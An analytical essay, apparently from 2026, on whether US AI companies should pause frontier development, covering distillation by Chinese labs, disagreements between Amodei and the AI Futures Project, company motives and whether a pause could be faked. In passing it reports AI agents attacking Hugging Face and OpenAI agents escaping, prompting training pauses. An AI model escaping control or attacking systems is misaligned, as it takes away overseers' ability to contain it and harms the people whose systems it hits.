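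A slowdown in America might slow China too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation, and may also steal American methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that weaker American models would give them less to copy. If so, a short slowdown would shrink America's lead by less than the length of the slowdown. Chinese companies could still make discoveries of their own, and the more they make, the weaker this argument becomes.

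The AI Futures Project and Amodei disagree most about how much time is needed to make the risk very small. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. He therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China, and if China refused, resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risk very small without stopping, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

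### What changed the companies' position

On 4 June, more than a month before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The July petition also discusses automated research and does not mention the attack. Faster progress is therefore a better explanation than the attack for the companies' interest in being able to slow down.

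The accident better explains why they moved from wanting that ability to using it. OpenAI paused some training after the July attack and, according to a Fortune headline on 26 September, paused a second time after its agents escaped again. Jacob Coxon's resignation, four days before Amodei's September essay, added to the pressure.

The companies may also have wanted more predictable rules. Nolan reports that by July the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. A company that already has to wait for officials may prefer limits that it helped design and that also apply to its rivals.

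The campaigners' 2023 letter called for shared rules and independent audits years before Amodei proposed much the same in the first two steps of his plan. But he dismisses the letter's main demand, and he could have taken the idea of audits from evaluators he already worked with. The safety community had more obvious influence through its members inside the companies. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest and joined Anthropic, signed the July petition, as did Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. None of the executives credited the protesters, though they would have little reason to do so even if the protests had affected them.

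### Whether restraint helps the leader

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race. The government would require Anthropic's competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. Karpf also remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Announcing the training delay after the stock market debut did Anthropic no visible harm. Its shares rose 15.9% that day (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of why they rose.

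Compulsory audits would suit a company that already has them, and a freeze on progress would preserve the leader's position. But a waiting rule that applied only to models that advance the frontier would make the leader wait while a company just behind it caught up. The executives' opinions also don't match their companies' positions in the race, since Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that were behind, and only Musk supported Amodei.

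A company can also easily claim to have postponed training when it had nothing ready to train. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to check whether the pause is real. It has already found that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a competitor releases a better model first, Anthropic will find it harder to keep its promise to wait beyond January if security is inadequate.
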